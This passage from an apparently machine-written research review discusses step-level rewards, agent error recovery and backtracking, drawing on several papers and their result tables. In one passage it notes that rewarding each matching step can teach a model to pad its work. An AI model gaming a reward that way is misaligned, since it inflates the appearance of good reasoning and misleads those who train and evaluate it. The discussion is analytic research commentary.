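Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt. They also cite R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 as models that learned to reason from checks of the final answer. This is weak evidence on self-correction, because a method can fail in large-scale training for many reasons unrelated to how it treats repaired mistakes.

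### Step rewards without a learned judge

A very small model can do well with step rewards alone. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps whose result matched a calculation in the reference solution. They also penalized solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

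| Reward | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.73% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.40% |
| Final answer only | 53.75% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.30% |

This reward penalizes repaired mistakes. Suppose the reference solution to the counting problem contains the results 50, 33, 16 and 67. The solution with the repaired mistake would match on four of its six steps, because neither the wrong total of 83 nor the check on the numbers from 1 to 6 appears in the reference. It would score about 0.67, while a clean solution would score 1. Even so, the model trained only on this reward was the most accurate of the five.

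Such a penalty may not lower GSM8K scores much. Nearly 90% of the test problems take two to five steps, so a model can do well by working carefully and has less need to recover from mistakes. Each result also comes from a single run, so small gaps, such as the one between the bottom two rows, may be due to chance.

Palandye and colleagues examined the reasoning in solutions to a sample of 45 problems. Only 10 of the solutions from the steps-only model were logically well formed, compared with 18 for the model trained on final answers and 27 for the model that got 90% of its reward from steps. The steps-only solutions were also the longest relative to the reference. The paper's abstract describes them as more valid and closer to the reference in length, but the paper's figures show the opposite.

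The steps-only model sometimes repeated steps or drifted away from the solution before returning to the right calculation. This looks like recovery, although the reward gave no credit for it. Palandye and colleagues didn't count these cases, so it is unclear whether training made them more or less common. The long solutions aren't good evidence of healthy self-correction, because a reward for each matching step can also teach a model to pad its work.

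### Keeping the repair and dropping the mistake

Step labels can help a model learn to recover from mistakes if they are used to select what it imitates. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, built training data for computer-use agents this way. Their system grows a tree of attempts at each task. It revisits fragile points in successful attempts to find new ways of failing. In failed attempts, it returns to the mistake and tries to recover from there, using advice from neighbouring branches.

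Two step-level judges pick out the right steps from both successful and failed attempts. One checks the agent's plan and agrees with people 88.7% of the time, and the other checks the execution and agrees 90.6% of the time. The agent learns to produce only the steps that pass. Earlier mistakes stay in the record as context, so the agent learns how to respond to them. Ma and colleagues used the same idea when they skipped the wrong solutions in their examples.

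A harsh judge could also do damage here by rejecting corrective steps because they follow a mistake. Those steps would then disappear from the training data, and the agent would have no examples of recovery to learn from. The agreement figures cover all kinds of steps, so agreement on corrective steps alone could be lower than 90%.

To measure recovery from mistakes, Bu and colleagues made a benchmark of 1,216 cases from real failures by computer-use agents. Each case replays an attempt to a point after the mistake, where the agent under test takes over. The agent has to notice that something is wrong and still complete the task.

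Recovery gets harder the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the strongest agents tested, completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 33.5% when it took over five steps after. OpenCUA-32B fell from 37.2% to 25.9%. Agents had more trouble recovering from mistakes in planning, or in judging how far the task had progressed, than from misplaced clicks.

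Bu and colleagues compared several training sets of 100,000 examples on the same 7-billion-parameter model. In the table, a reflection is a step in which the agent responds usefully to an earlier mistake.

| Training examples | Noticed the error | Recovered and finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations without reflections | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| Human demonstrations, 10% reflections on human mistakes | 17.2% | 11.5% |
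| Human demonstrations, 10% reflections on agents' mistakes | 26.6% | 19.5% |
| Agents' attempts only, 10% reflections | 32.1% | 22.1% |

Replacing a tenth of the training examples with reflections on agents' own mistakes nearly doubled the recovery rate, while reflections on human mistakes barely changed it. People's slips tend to be obvious immediately, whereas an agent may follow a bad plan for several steps before anything looks wrong.

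Success on ordinary OSWorld tasks peaked at 21.4% when reflections made up 10% of the data. At 30%, it fell to 14.8%, below the result with no reflections. The finished agents sometimes reflected too much and wasted their limited steps.

This was imitation training, so it doesn't show what step scores do as rewards. But the benchmark measures the ability to recover, which the *SeekJudge* experiments did not. Running it on agents trained from the same starting point, with and without step scores, would show fairly directly whether the scores had reduced that ability.

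### When backtracking doesn't pay

A fall in backtracking is a loss only if the backtracking was useful. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested whether backtracking helps by training small models from scratch on two puzzles. The first was CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and the second was Sudoku with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in at the start.

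Qin and colleagues trained two models for each puzzle. The backtracking model learned from the full record of a systematic search, including the dead ends, while the other learned only from correct solutions. On new puzzles, the backtracking model wrote one long search, and the other made many independent attempts and succeeded if any of them was right. Both were given the same amount of computation.

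The backtracking model did worse than independent attempts on CountDown and better on Sudoku. Sudoku takes many more moves to solve, which seems to be why backtracking helps there. A correct solution to either puzzle is also trivial to recognise, which gave independent attempts an advantage they wouldn't have on many real tasks.

On CountDown, the backtracking model learned the weaknesses of the search it imitated. That search solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles where the search did. The other model usually needed fewer than ten attempts. Enlarging the backtracking model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, but leaving one intermediate step out of its training examples made it perform about as well as the other model. Some of the written search was apparently unnecessary, since the model could look one step ahead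 without writing anything down.

There would have been some justification for a judge to penalize this kind of backtracking. If training with step scores led a CountDown model to explore fewer dead ends, its backtracking count would fall, which would look like a loss even though the model had improved.

Reinforcement learning changed the comparison when Qin and colleagues trained both CountDown models further with GRPO on puzzles the models had already seen. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of new puzzles at the longest output length allowed, more than the search it had learned from, and its mistakes became less like that search's. The other model became much better at solving a puzzle in one attempt, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped little. The backtracking model had started out worse, but it kept gaining from extra computation after training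 because it could still try something else when an idea failed.
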